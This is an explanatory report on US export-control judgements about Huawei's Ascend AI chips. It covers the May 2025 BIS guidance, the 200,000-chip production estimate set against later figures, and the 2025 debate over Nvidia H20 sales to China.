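# US government assessments of Huawei's Ascend chips and the export-control argument

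## The May 2025 guidance on using Huawei's Ascend chips

In 2025 and 2026, US officials made several public judgements about Ascend, a line of AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei. In May 2025 they warned that using the chips could break US law. A month later they told Congress that Huawei could make very few of them, and afterwards they reportedly concluded that Huawei's systems rivalled those of Nvidia, the American market leader. Both advocates and opponents of selling Nvidia chips to China have drawn on these judgements.

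AI chips multiply and add many numbers at once. Training and running AI models consist mostly of this arithmetic, so a country's stock of these chips limits how much AI it can build and use. The US has restricted which chips Nvidia may sell to China since October 2022 because US officials see military and cyber uses in advanced AI. Nvidia responded by making weaker chips that fell just below the limits, and the government tightened the limits in October 2023.

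The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), sets out which goods, software and technology need a US licence, and for which countries and customers. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with items under the EAR without a BIS licence. It added Huawei in May 2019, after US prosecutors had charged the company with violating sanctions on Iran, and in 2020 it widened the restriction to many goods made abroad with American tools. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then stopped making Huawei's chips. Huawei turned to SMIC, the largest chipmaker in mainland China, which led to the Ascend 910B, followed by the 910C and 910D.

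On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Biden administration had issued the rule in January, and companies would have had to comply with it from 15 May. BIS also issued three pieces of guidance to industry with the announcement, two of them on American chips. The other, *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), covered Chinese chips and applied even to people who only use them.

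### How US law reaches a Chinese chip

General Prohibition 10 (GP10) is an older provision of the EAR. It forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, transport, service or use an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation of the EAR has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with that item. Laws against handling stolen goods work in a similar way: the offence depends on the history of the goods and on what the handler knows of it. "Knowledge" has a wide meaning here. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, points out that it includes awareness of a high probability that a violation exists. (Lichtenbaum, now a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling, was once the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration.)

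So BIS needed to argue that US law covers the chip, that someone broke that law in making it, and that the user knows about the violation.

The guidance relied on the foreign direct product rule to cover these chips. Under that rule, an item made entirely abroad falls under the EAR, regardless of its American content, if it is the direct product of certain US software or technology, or if it was made in a factory whose main equipment is such a product. BIS reasoned that any advanced AI chip from a Chinese company was probably designed with American software, made in a factory with such equipment, or both. It applied this reasoning to chips made inside or outside China, which matters for the 910C because TSMC made part of its silicon.

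For the violation, BIS named three points in a chip's production at which somebody had probably needed a licence:

- The designer sends the design files to the factory.
- The factory sends the finished chips back to the designer or seller.
- A company that carries one of two special markings on the Entity List takes part in any transaction behind the chip.

Huawei carries one of those markings, so its involvement in making an Ascend chip is enough to raise the listed-company problem. BIS wrote that there was a "high probability" that production had required a licence and that, unless somebody had obtained it, one or more violations had likely taken place. It did not show that a licence was missing in any given case. BIS should know which licences it has granted, but a buyer in Bangkok or Dubai does not have those records.

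BIS therefore presumed that GP10 applies to Chinese chips above a performance threshold, and it gave the 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. Buyers can try to rebut the presumption. BIS told them to confirm with their supplier, before doing anything with such a chip, that BIS had authorised both the transfer of the design to the factory and the transfer of the chip out of the factory. The supplier will often be Huawei or a reseller, and if no licence exists it has nothing to confirm, so in practice the check works as a ban. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) describes the presumption as possible but challenging to overcome. It adds that BIS's licence exceptions for advanced chips don't help, because GP10 requires a separate waiver. A chip designed and made without American tools would fall outside the EAR,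 and therefore outside GP10, but BIS didn't describe how a buyer could prove this.

BIS will not pursue anyone who obtains such a chip solely to find out what it can do, for instance by destructive testing. For everyone else, it listed penalties of imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges. *Why “Using” Huawei Ascend 910B Can Violate U.S. Export Rules* (Hamamoto, 2026), an explainer from a Japanese seller of compliance software, puts the civil maximum at about $360,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and the criminal maximum for an individual at $1 million and 20 years in prison. The Entity List may be a greater risk for a foreign data-centre operator. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* warns that companies abroad that use Huawei's AI chips, especially to train models, risk being added to it, and a listed company needs a licence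 to buy American chips.

### Which chips are powerful enough

The presumption covers only chips that meet the technical description in 3A090, the EAR's classification for advanced AI chips. BIS wrote that classification to decide which chips need a licence before they go to China. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Including bit length allows a single scale to cover both fast arithmetic with short numbers and slower arithmetic with long ones. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090 outright.

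Hamamoto gives the 910B's nominal speed as about 320 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 640 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The usual figures for the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, are 148 trillion and 296 trillion. That gives:

- 910B: 320 × 16 = 5,120, and likewise 640 × 8 = 5,120
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368, and likewise 296 × 8 = 2,368

The 910B crosses the line, and the H20 gets just under halfway to it.

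The 910B exceeds the TPP threshold of 4,800 by only about 7%, and its speeds here come from a vendor's summary of trade reports, so a slower version of the chip could fall below the threshold. That version would probably still be controlled, because 3A090 also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they have at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon. The 910B, at a reported 665 square millimetres, has about 7.7. A lighter tier of control starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, and the H20 is 32 points below that. Nvidia had clearly designed the H20 to fit the rule, but by the time of the guidance BIS had imposed a licence requirement on it in a separate letter to the company.

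The threshold is the only judgement of quality in the guidance. By treating the 910B as a 3A090 chip, BIS placed it above the level at which Nvidia can no longer sell freely in China. Advocates of sales can fairly cite this, but TPP measures only arithmetic performance, not memory speed, software or reliability. It also does not measure how many chips Huawei can produce.

### The change of wording

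In its press release of 13 May, BIS announced guidance that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world violates" US export controls. The revised version, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), is still dated 13 May but describes the guidance as "alerting industry to the risks" of using Chinese chips. BIS had made the change by 16 May, the date of an entry in Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) that records an updated press release. Hamamoto places the change later, around 20 May and after Chinese protests.

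Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) noted that BIS kept the guidance itself in place. BIS addressed the guidance to all persons and companies "in the United States and abroad", so the first press release, in May 2025, gave a fair summary of its reach with "anywhere in the world". But the press release said "violates", while the guidance says "risks violating" and relies on a presumption. On BIS's own reasoning, a particular use is an offence only if the chip falls under the EAR, somebody in its production lacked a licence they needed, and the user knows of this or is aware that it is highly probable. BIS withdrew the "violates" sentence within days, and its guidance never supported the claim that all use of Ascend chips is illegal.

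### What notice changes

The May 2025 guidance explained how BIS read existing law and did not change it. If running a 910B was an offence on 14 May, after the guidance came out, it had already been one on 12 May, before it did. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 regulation that restricts Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, does change the law. Unlike the guidance, it amends numbered parts of the EAR, has an effective date and invites public comment for 60 days.

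Before the guidance, a cloud company could plausibly have claimed not to know how Huawei's chips were made. BIS has since told the whole industry that there is a high probability that a required licence was missing, and awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge under the EAR. Lichtenbaum concludes that BIS has effectively established the knowledge element in advance, so a company caught using such a chip may be liable unless it can show that BIS authorised the chip's production. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) compares the guidance to an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence, except that the guidance was addressed to everyone.

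The guidance has a precedent. GP10 used to come up mainly when a company discovered its own illegal export, reported it, and then needed permission to keep handling the goods. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS published a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia or Belarus in apparent violation of the EAR, and warned that anyone who serviced them, in any country, risked a penalty. The Ascend list uses the same method with weaker evidence, because BIS listed each aircraft for its own flights, while the case against an Ascend chip is an inference about how the whole class of chips must have been made.

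The lawyers mostly question how broadly BIS means to apply the guidance. In meetings with industry groups, according to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials treated nearly any activity connected with such a chip as a GP10 problem. A company would be at risk if it exported a part that someone else will build into a server with an Ascend chip, or if it supplied updates for software that supports the chip, which BIS would count as servicing it. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis unclear, because the exporter of the server part never handles the chip, and suggests that BIS publish its interpretation with reasons. Crowell & Moring note that when a foreign company uses a Chinese chip in its own country, the only link to US jurisdiction is the foreign direct product rule, and BIS has only asserted that the rule applies.

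How much this matters depends on the penalty. BIS might have to defend the whole chain of inference before a judge to impose a fine. But it can put a foreign company on the Entity List on national-security grounds even if nobody has broken US law, as Crowell & Moring also observe. The threat of being listed therefore works on companies that depend on American chips or software, whether or not the legal argument would survive a challenge.

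### China's response

On 19 May, China's Commerce Ministry complained that even the softened announcement was still discriminatory in essence and would distort the market (Li, 2025, *China Urges U.S. to Stop Undercutting Trade Talks with AI Chip Guidance*). The government also accused Washington of undermining the trade talks that the two sides had just held in Geneva, according to The Japan Times. On 21 May, the ministry warned that anyone who implements the US measures, or helps to, may be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

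Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* explains what that could mean. Under Article 12 of the law, a Chinese company can sue anyone who harms it by carrying out a foreign government's discriminatory restrictions, and under rules of March 2025 officials can summon the offender and order corrections. Neither text defines "assisting", so a company that asks its supplier for proof of a licence, as BIS advises, might be assisting. The law also lacks the waiver that the European Union's equivalent offers. But Article 12 has been enforced extremely rarely. In the one publicly known case, a European firm withheld nearly 100 million yuan from a Chinese builder of an oil-storage module after the US Treasury sanctioned the builder. The lawsuit forced the firm to get a US licence and pay.

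A multinational with a subsidiary in China therefore risks a US penalty if the subsidiary buys Ascend chips, and a Chinese penalty if the subsidiary cites the guidance as its reason for refusing them.

### Enforcement and buyers since May 2025

No BIS penalty based on the guidance has become public in the nearly nineteen months since it was issued. BIS has been pursuing other kinds of chip cases. Kharon, a company that sells sanctions and export-control data, found that almost every case in a burst of BIS penalties in early 2026 involved sending items to SMIC. In June BIS (2026) announced that the German company Bosch would pay $36 million for shipping Huawei about $72 million worth of foreign-made components. Bosch was not accused of using Huawei's chips. Its shipments began in September 2020, almost six years before the settlement, which is a reason not to read much into the lack of known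 Ascend penalties so far.

BIS promised to update its list of chips as needed, but there is no sign that it has added any. In November 2025 the list still held only the 910B, 910C and 910D, and no later version with Huawei's newer 950 series has surfaced. The absence of the 950 series matters little legally, because BIS called the list illustrative and applied the presumption to every Chinese chip that meets 3A090. The guidance's legal basis has meanwhile become somewhat stronger. The November 2026 regulation formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, on which the guidance depends.

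Malaysia was the first public test of the warning. On 19 May 2025, six days after the guidance, the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched an AI cloud that, according to Developing Telecoms, ran on eight Ascend chips. Two private firms, Skyvast and Leadyo, planned to deploy 3,000 chips by 2026. (Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025) reports 3,000 servers, which would be a much larger order, since an AI server commonly holds eight chips.) Teo's office withdrew the remarks within a day without explanation. A ministry then said that the project was not the government's and that Malaysia remained committed to all applicable export-control laws. According to Malay Mail (2025), Huawei told reporters that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. That is hard to reconcile with the eight chips at the launch unless someone else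 supplied them.

The guidance may have prompted the retraction by frightening a buyer, but political attention is just as likely a cause. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had already shared reports of the speech as justification for repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, on the argument that countries that cannot buy American chips will turn to Huawei (Fortune, 2025). A small government might well back away from that kind of attention even without a legal warning. The episode was weak evidence that Huawei was ready to take over foreign markets, since it involved only eight chips and a plan that officials disowned the next day.

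Malaysia again considered using Ascend chips in September 2026. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the government was leaning towards the 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). The government had signed nothing, and *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) confirms that it had announced no supplier. BIS had named the 910C in its guidance, and a purchase would make Malaysia's the first foreign government known to have openly preferred Chinese AI chips to American ones. *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a fuller version of the Bloomberg report in Ukrainian, adds that Malaysian officials regarded the choice as purely commercial. It also says that Huawei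 was competing to build a data centre for the Egyptian government, and that the Trump administration was working on a counter-bid.

Under the November 2026 regulation, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced American chips to Malaysia, unless the recipient belongs to a US-headquartered company, because it fears the chips will end up in China. A Malaysian ministry that wants Nvidia chips therefore has to wait for Washington's approval, while the Ascend chips it might buy instead still carry the risk that BIS described in May 2025.

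## The June 2025 estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips

Three weeks after BIS issued its guidance, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that China would probably make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. On 12 June Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave the same number as the government's estimate of how many Huawei could make.

### Lutnick's answer on 4 June

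Lutnick testified at a Senate Appropriations subcommittee hearing on his department's budget, *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025). Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, asked how many advanced chips China would make that year. According to Rev's unofficial transcript, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*, Lutnick first replied that the Chinese "say they're making them and they are not", and added that the US had restricted the tools for the highest-quality chips. Coons then mentioned a Financial Times report of fewer than 400,000 chips, and Lutnick said it was "probably closer to 200,000". He cited no source, and he might not have given a number if Coons hadn't offered one first.

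Neither man said which chips he meant. Zuhair's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Says China Is Far Behind* quotes a Bloomberg report that described them as the kind used to train AI services "or run smartphones". The number can't include phone chips, because Huawei ships tens of millions of phones, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power. But Lutnick could have meant either Huawei's AI chips or those of every Chinese company, and by later counts Huawei makes only about half of China's AI chips. A minute before giving the estimate, he had also said that the US was making 200,000 wafers. That figure is unrelated, because a wafer is a disc of silicon from which a factory cuts many chips.

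### Kessler's testimony on 12 June

Kessler clarified some of this eight days later before a subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (House of Representatives, *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget*, 2025). Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, asked whether Lutnick's 200,000 was the government's formal estimate, and whether it covered only Huawei or all Chinese AI chips (Zafar, *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Kessler said "our assessment" was that Huawei could produce "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips in 2025, and he projected that most or all of them would go to companies in China (full answer in Reuters, *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, 2025).

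The number was now the government's own estimate, and it was an upper limit for Huawei alone. Kessler didn't explain how BIS had arrived at it. MeriTalk reports that Coons still used the broader version later, citing Lutnick as having told Congress that China could make only 200,000 advanced chips a year.

Kessler also warned against "a false sense of security". China was investing huge amounts to make more and better chips, he said, and was "catching up quickly". Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, called 200,000 a surprisingly small number and asked how China was closing the gap. Kessler answered that the US would get American AI chips into use around the world, through deals such as those President Trump had just made in the Middle East, and would use export controls to keep American technology out of the products of companies like Huawei. He admitted that the controls had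 also encouraged adversaries to look for other ways to get advanced technology, and that they were good at finding them.

The estimate of 200,000 chips supports the second part of this policy better than the first. Sacks argued that buyers without American chips will turn to Huawei. Coons had told Lutnick on 4 June that he didn't accept that kind of argument in the case of the United Arab Emirates. Kessler's testimony supports Coons's position, since a company that makes at most 200,000 chips and delivers nearly all of them in China has few left to export. Kessler's case for spreading American chips abroad depended on his forecast that China would catch up.

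Kessler was also there to ask for the $303 million that the administration wanted for BIS, which he described as the largest investment in the bureau's history, according to Axios. A low figure for Huawei suggested that export controls were working, while a rapidly closing gap was a reason to give BIS more staff to enforce them. The funding request is a reason to want to see the method behind the estimate, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

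### What the figure counts

Kessler estimated production capacity, meaning how many chips Huawei and its suppliers could make in one year. Shipments can exceed capacity if a company has parts or finished chips in stock, or fall below it if customers don't want the product. ChinaTalk's *Ren Zhengfei in the People's Daily* quotes a press report that executives at ByteDance and Tencent, two Chinese technology companies with large businesses abroad, worried that using Huawei's chips would attract scrutiny from the US government.

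It also matters whether an estimate counts chips or dies. A die is a single piece of processed silicon, and a finished chip may contain more than one. The 910C combines two of the dies that Huawei uses in the 910B, so making 200,000 910Cs takes 400,000 dies. Kessler said "chip", which normally means the finished product, but he didn't say how many would be 910Cs. Press reports often give both figures together. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, for instance, relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned about 600,000 910Cs for 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line.

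### The stock of foreign dies and memory

The largest gap in the estimate is Huawei's stock of foreign parts. In 2024 Huawei got around the 2020 restrictions by buying roughly $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis puts the haul at 2.9 million dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* divides them into enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs:

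800,000 × 1 + 1,050,000 × 2 = 2,900,000 dies

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Its speed limits how fast a large model can run. Chinese memory makers could produce very little HBM in 2025. But Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of it in late 2024, Epoch AI estimates, before new US controls took effect. (Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* gives SemiAnalysis's figure of about 11.4 million stacks from the Korean company Samsung.) Each stack holds 16 gigabytes and a 910C has 128, so it needs eight stacks. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stockpile went to Huawei and that 80% of the chips survive packaging, which gives:

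13,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 8 = about 1,040,000 910Cs

Notebookcheck reports that the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei 910C and found a TSMC die and Samsung memory.

The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* gives SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024. Even if all of those had been 910Cs with two TSMC dies each, about 1.9 million dies would have remained for 2025, enough for more than 900,000 additional 910Cs. On these figures, Huawei could have shipped several times Kessler's limit in 2025 without any new dies from SMIC.

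Kessler's number might still be right if he meant only chips that Chinese factories could make from scratch. But he didn't say so, and BIS guidance from a month earlier also covered Chinese chips made outside China.

The 200,000 limit looks low even for Chinese factories alone. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910B's size. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) cites an estimate by the Japanese bank Mizuho that around 30% of 910C output worked. If that yield applies to each die, a wafer produces about 24 good ones. At two dies each, 200,000 910Cs would then take some 17,000 wafers, about a third of one month's capacity. This rough calculation doesn't refute Kessler, because SMIC also makes phone processors and other advanced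 chips, and its real yield may have been worse. But it means his limit depended heavily on how SMIC divided up its wafers, which can change quickly.

### Other estimates of Huawei's 2025 output

In May 2025, before Kessler testified, Mizuho analyst Vijay Rakesh made a much higher forecast of 700,000 Ascend chips shipped that year, TechNode reports. In September, in SemiAnalysis's detailed study *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) traced the supply to the stock of TSMC dies and named memory as the next bottleneck. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 chips for 2025, according to The Decoder.

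Estimates made after the year ended were close to that. The market research firm IDC put Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 812,000 AI chips, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000. Epoch AI's estimate is less independent of SemiAnalysis than IDC's, because Epoch AI takes some of its data on Chinese memory from that firm, while IDC tracks sales of AI servers. Still, four estimates now fall between 700,000 and 812,000, and Kessler's upper limit is about a quarter of that. The Financial Times figure that Coons quoted, and that Lutnick halved, was also too low, but closer.

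Bloomberg's sources said that 600,000 910Cs in 2026 would be roughly double the 2025 output, which implies that Huawei made about 300,000 in 2025. Epoch AI counts 610,000 for late 2024 and 2025 together, so the two estimates differ on how many of Huawei's chips were 910Cs, the stronger model. Even the lower figure, which excludes 910Bs, is about 50% above Kessler's limit for all Ascend chips. US officials reportedly came to expect a few million chips for 2026.

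Kessler's projection that most or all of the chips would stay in China has held up much better. IDC's figure of 812,000 is for shipments within China, and it matches SemiAnalysis's and Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's entire output. Huawei also had plenty of unmet demand at home. According to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, companies in China bought about 4 million AI cards in 2025, so Huawei supplied about a fifth of them. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million.

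### 200,000 chips in H100 equivalents

Because chips vary in power, analysts often convert chip counts into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. For the 910C, Epoch AI divides the chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 989 trillion operations per second. TechNode reports up to 800 trillion for the 910C, so one 910C equals about 0.81 of an H100 on paper, and 200,000 of them equal about 162,000 H100s.

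In practice the 910C probably does worse. TrendForce (2025) mentions a report that it reaches 60% of an H100's performance, and Notebookcheck puts it at about half, which would reduce the total to the equivalent of 120,000 or 100,000 H100s. If all 200,000 chips were 910Bs, which Hamamoto says perform 320 trillion operations per second, they would equal about 65,000 H100s.

On 10 June, two days before Kessler testified, the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily published an interview in which Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said that the US had "exaggerated Huawei's achievements" and that the company's individual chips were still one generation behind, according to ChinaTalk's translation. That same week, the White House put Chinese AI chips one to two years behind American ones, according to Reuters. Ren wasn't talking about production numbers, so the interview doesn't corroborate the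 200,000 estimate. A company under sanctions also has an interest in looking less threatening than it is, although Ren played down the effect of export controls in the same interview, as Fortune notes.

Allen (2025) told the Senate that the largest AI data-centre cluster already contained more than 200,000 chips in March 2025. By Kessler's estimate, Huawei would have needed more than a year to make enough chips for that one site, and they would have been weaker. Zafar cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Nvidia shipped at least two million AI chips in 2024 to its largest customers, which included the big US cloud companies and some non-American firms. If each Nvidia chip counts as one H100, Huawei's 200,000 chips would be equivalent to 5% to 8% of those purchases.

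The corrected estimate narrows this gap but doesn't close it. On paper, 800,000 Ascend chips equal about 650,000 H100s if all of them are 910Cs, and about 400,000 if Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 910Cs is right and the rest are 910Bs. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and many of them were considerably more powerful than an H100. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which used Kessler's figure in July to argue against H20 sales, was therefore right that Huawei couldn't match Nvidia's output. But an estimate of how much of China's demand Huawei could meet would have been about four times too low if it relied on the 200,000 figure.

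## The 2025 debate over selling Nvidia's H20 to China

In July 2025, a month after Kessler's testimony, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the H20 in China. The debate that followed was largely about how much of China's demand Huawei could meet. H20s would displace Huawei's chips if Huawei could supply every Chinese buyer, but they would mostly add to China's computing power if it could supply only some. Both sides wanted to keep the US ahead. Sacks, a White House official who argued for the sales, calls himself a "China hawk" in Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025).

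### April to August 2025

The H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, but Nvidia kept the chip's memory fast. According to Epoch AI, analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory) or the same speed of communication with other chips. According to a filing quoted in TipRanks' *Nvidia sees Q1 charges of $5.5B due to H20 products*, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. US rules already banned that use. The Institute for Progress calculates in *The H20 Problem* that about 2,700 H20s in one place would count as a supercomputer, and Chinese companies had 1.3 million on order. Nvidia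 took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences to sell the H20 to China, as Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* recounts. In August the administration added the condition that Nvidia hand over 15% of its revenue from these sales. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* quotes Trump as saying that he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down.

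Meanwhile, the Chinese government was telling companies not to buy the H20. Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* relays a Financial Times report that Chinese leaders took offence at a television interview in which Lutnick explained the purpose of the sales.

### The case for sales

The case for selling the H20 began with the claim that Huawei was good enough to take the Chinese market. Sacks and Lutnick made this case in interviews on 15 July, and Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, made it in one on 30 July. Sacks didn't want to "hand Huawei the entire Chinese market" when Nvidia could win a big slice of it with a weaker chip, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA H20 AI chip ban was lifted to counter Huawei rising influence*. Lutnick called China "more than capable of building their own" chips, Quartz reports. Treasury Secretary Scott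 Bessent went further, saying that Huawei and others already had an equivalent to the H20. In June Sacks had put Nvidia one and a half to two years ahead of Huawei, according to Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*. The two claims are compatible because the H20 is much weaker than Nvidia's best chips.

Sacks then argued that Huawei would use its position in China to expand abroad. In Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025), he presents H20 sales as a way to keep Huawei from winning a larger share of the world market. Hassett worried about innovation as well as revenue. If China isn't buying American chips, he said, "they're innovating, making their own chips", and those could become the world standard (Pan, 2025, *White House Adviser Defends Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism*).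 Outside the government, Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* similarly argues that the harder it is for China to get American chips, the more it will invest in its own.

The advocates also thought the H20 was too old to do much harm. Sacks called it a "deprecated chip" on CNBC (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Lutnick ranked it as Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

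Finally, they expected Chinese developers who used Nvidia's software to stay dependent on it. Lutnick wanted to sell China enough that developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*), the remark that caused offence in Beijing. Developers usually program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a platform Nvidia has built up over nearly two decades. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature, and moving a project between them takes work. Rhodium Group agreed that this would give Nvidia plenty of buyers in the near term.

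These claims are hard to reconcile. If Huawei already has an equivalent chip, the H20 gives China little it couldn't get at home, but then Nvidia isn't "one step ahead", which Lutnick also said was the aim. If the H20 is clearly better, it gives China something new. The most consistent version is that the two chips are about equally useful and buyers prefer Nvidia's for its software. H20s would then displace Ascend chips, provided Huawei could have made enough Ascends.

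### The case against sales

Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, argued in a letter to Lutnick on 18 July that a ban was unlikely to "simply shift demand to domestic Chinese alternatives" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He cited Kessler's estimate of 200,000 chips and contrasted it with the 14 million AI chips he said US companies would deploy that year. The 14 million figure looks too high, since Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025 and Google probably made about 3 million.

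But the argument about quantity doesn't depend on Kessler's estimate. In April the Institute for Progress had estimated that Huawei's stockpiles would be enough for around a million 910Cs, which is close to later estimates, and still concluded that Chinese demand would far outstrip supply. It also cited a test in the EAR, under which a foreign product makes a US control ineffective only if it is comparable in quality and available in "sufficient quantities." Bessent's claim about an equivalent chip addresses only quality.

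Opponents also thought that the H20 was better than its age suggested. Running a model, known as inference, consists largely of repeatedly reading the model's stored numbers from memory as it produces text, so a chip with fast memory can do it well even if its arithmetic is slow. The Institute for Progress puts the H20 at 20% faster than an H100 for inference and the 910C at about 60% of an H100, which would make an H20 about twice as fast as a 910C. This ratio is rough because the two comparisons come from different sources. Patel and colleagues were less sure of the gap. They thought the H20 had much better software but was arguably comparable to the 910C.

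Inference also matters for building models, because developers now improve them by having them attempt many problems and learn from the results. Moolenaar credited H20s with enabling R1, the reasoning model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and thought that another Chinese company, Tencent, had almost certainly used a supercomputer's worth of them to train its Hunyuan-Large model. The evidence for Tencent is weaker than he implied, because the published instructions that mention H20s cover only fine-tuning, the last and smallest part of training. AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* focuses on deployment instead, arguing that H20s would let Chinese companies serve many more users and run many more AI agents, whether or not their models improved.

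Opponents also did not expect H20 sales to weaken China's support for Huawei. FDD's *Reversing Previous Restrictions, Washington Allows NVIDIA To Sell Advanced Chips to China* (2025) predicted that the sales would help China in the short term while its companies reduced their dependence on imports. Rhodium Group noted that energy-efficiency rules from 2024 already formally barred new H20 installations, and that Huawei was reportedly working on software to run CUDA-based models on Ascend chips. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) compares a chip to a generator, whose maker can't control what it powers after the sale or stop the customer from buying another brand next time. Anthropic and Google both moved most of their work off Nvidia's chips without any government telling them to.

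Beijing's reaction in August supports this view, because dependence on CUDA can't secure sales if the government tells companies not to buy. McGuire wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the refusal was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. That explanation has become weaker, because Washington approved the far stronger H200 in December 2025, and by June 2026 Chinese authorities still hadn't let companies buy the American chips on offer, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Sacks himself had come to doubt the strategy by then.

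### Moolenaar's moving limit

Moolenaar called it "the wrong comparison" to rank the H20 against other American chips, as Sacks and Lutnick had done. What mattered was how it compared with chips that China could get at home in large numbers. In a second letter, on 25 August, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) turned this into a proposal with two parts:

- Nvidia could sell China chips up to marginally better than the best that China makes at a commercially relevant scale. BIS would compare them on TPP, TPP per square millimetre, speed of communication between chips and memory bandwidth, and would update the limit from a yearly intelligence assessment.
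- China's aggregate compute, including both imported and domestic chips, could not exceed 10% of America's. BIS would refuse licences for sales that would break this cap.

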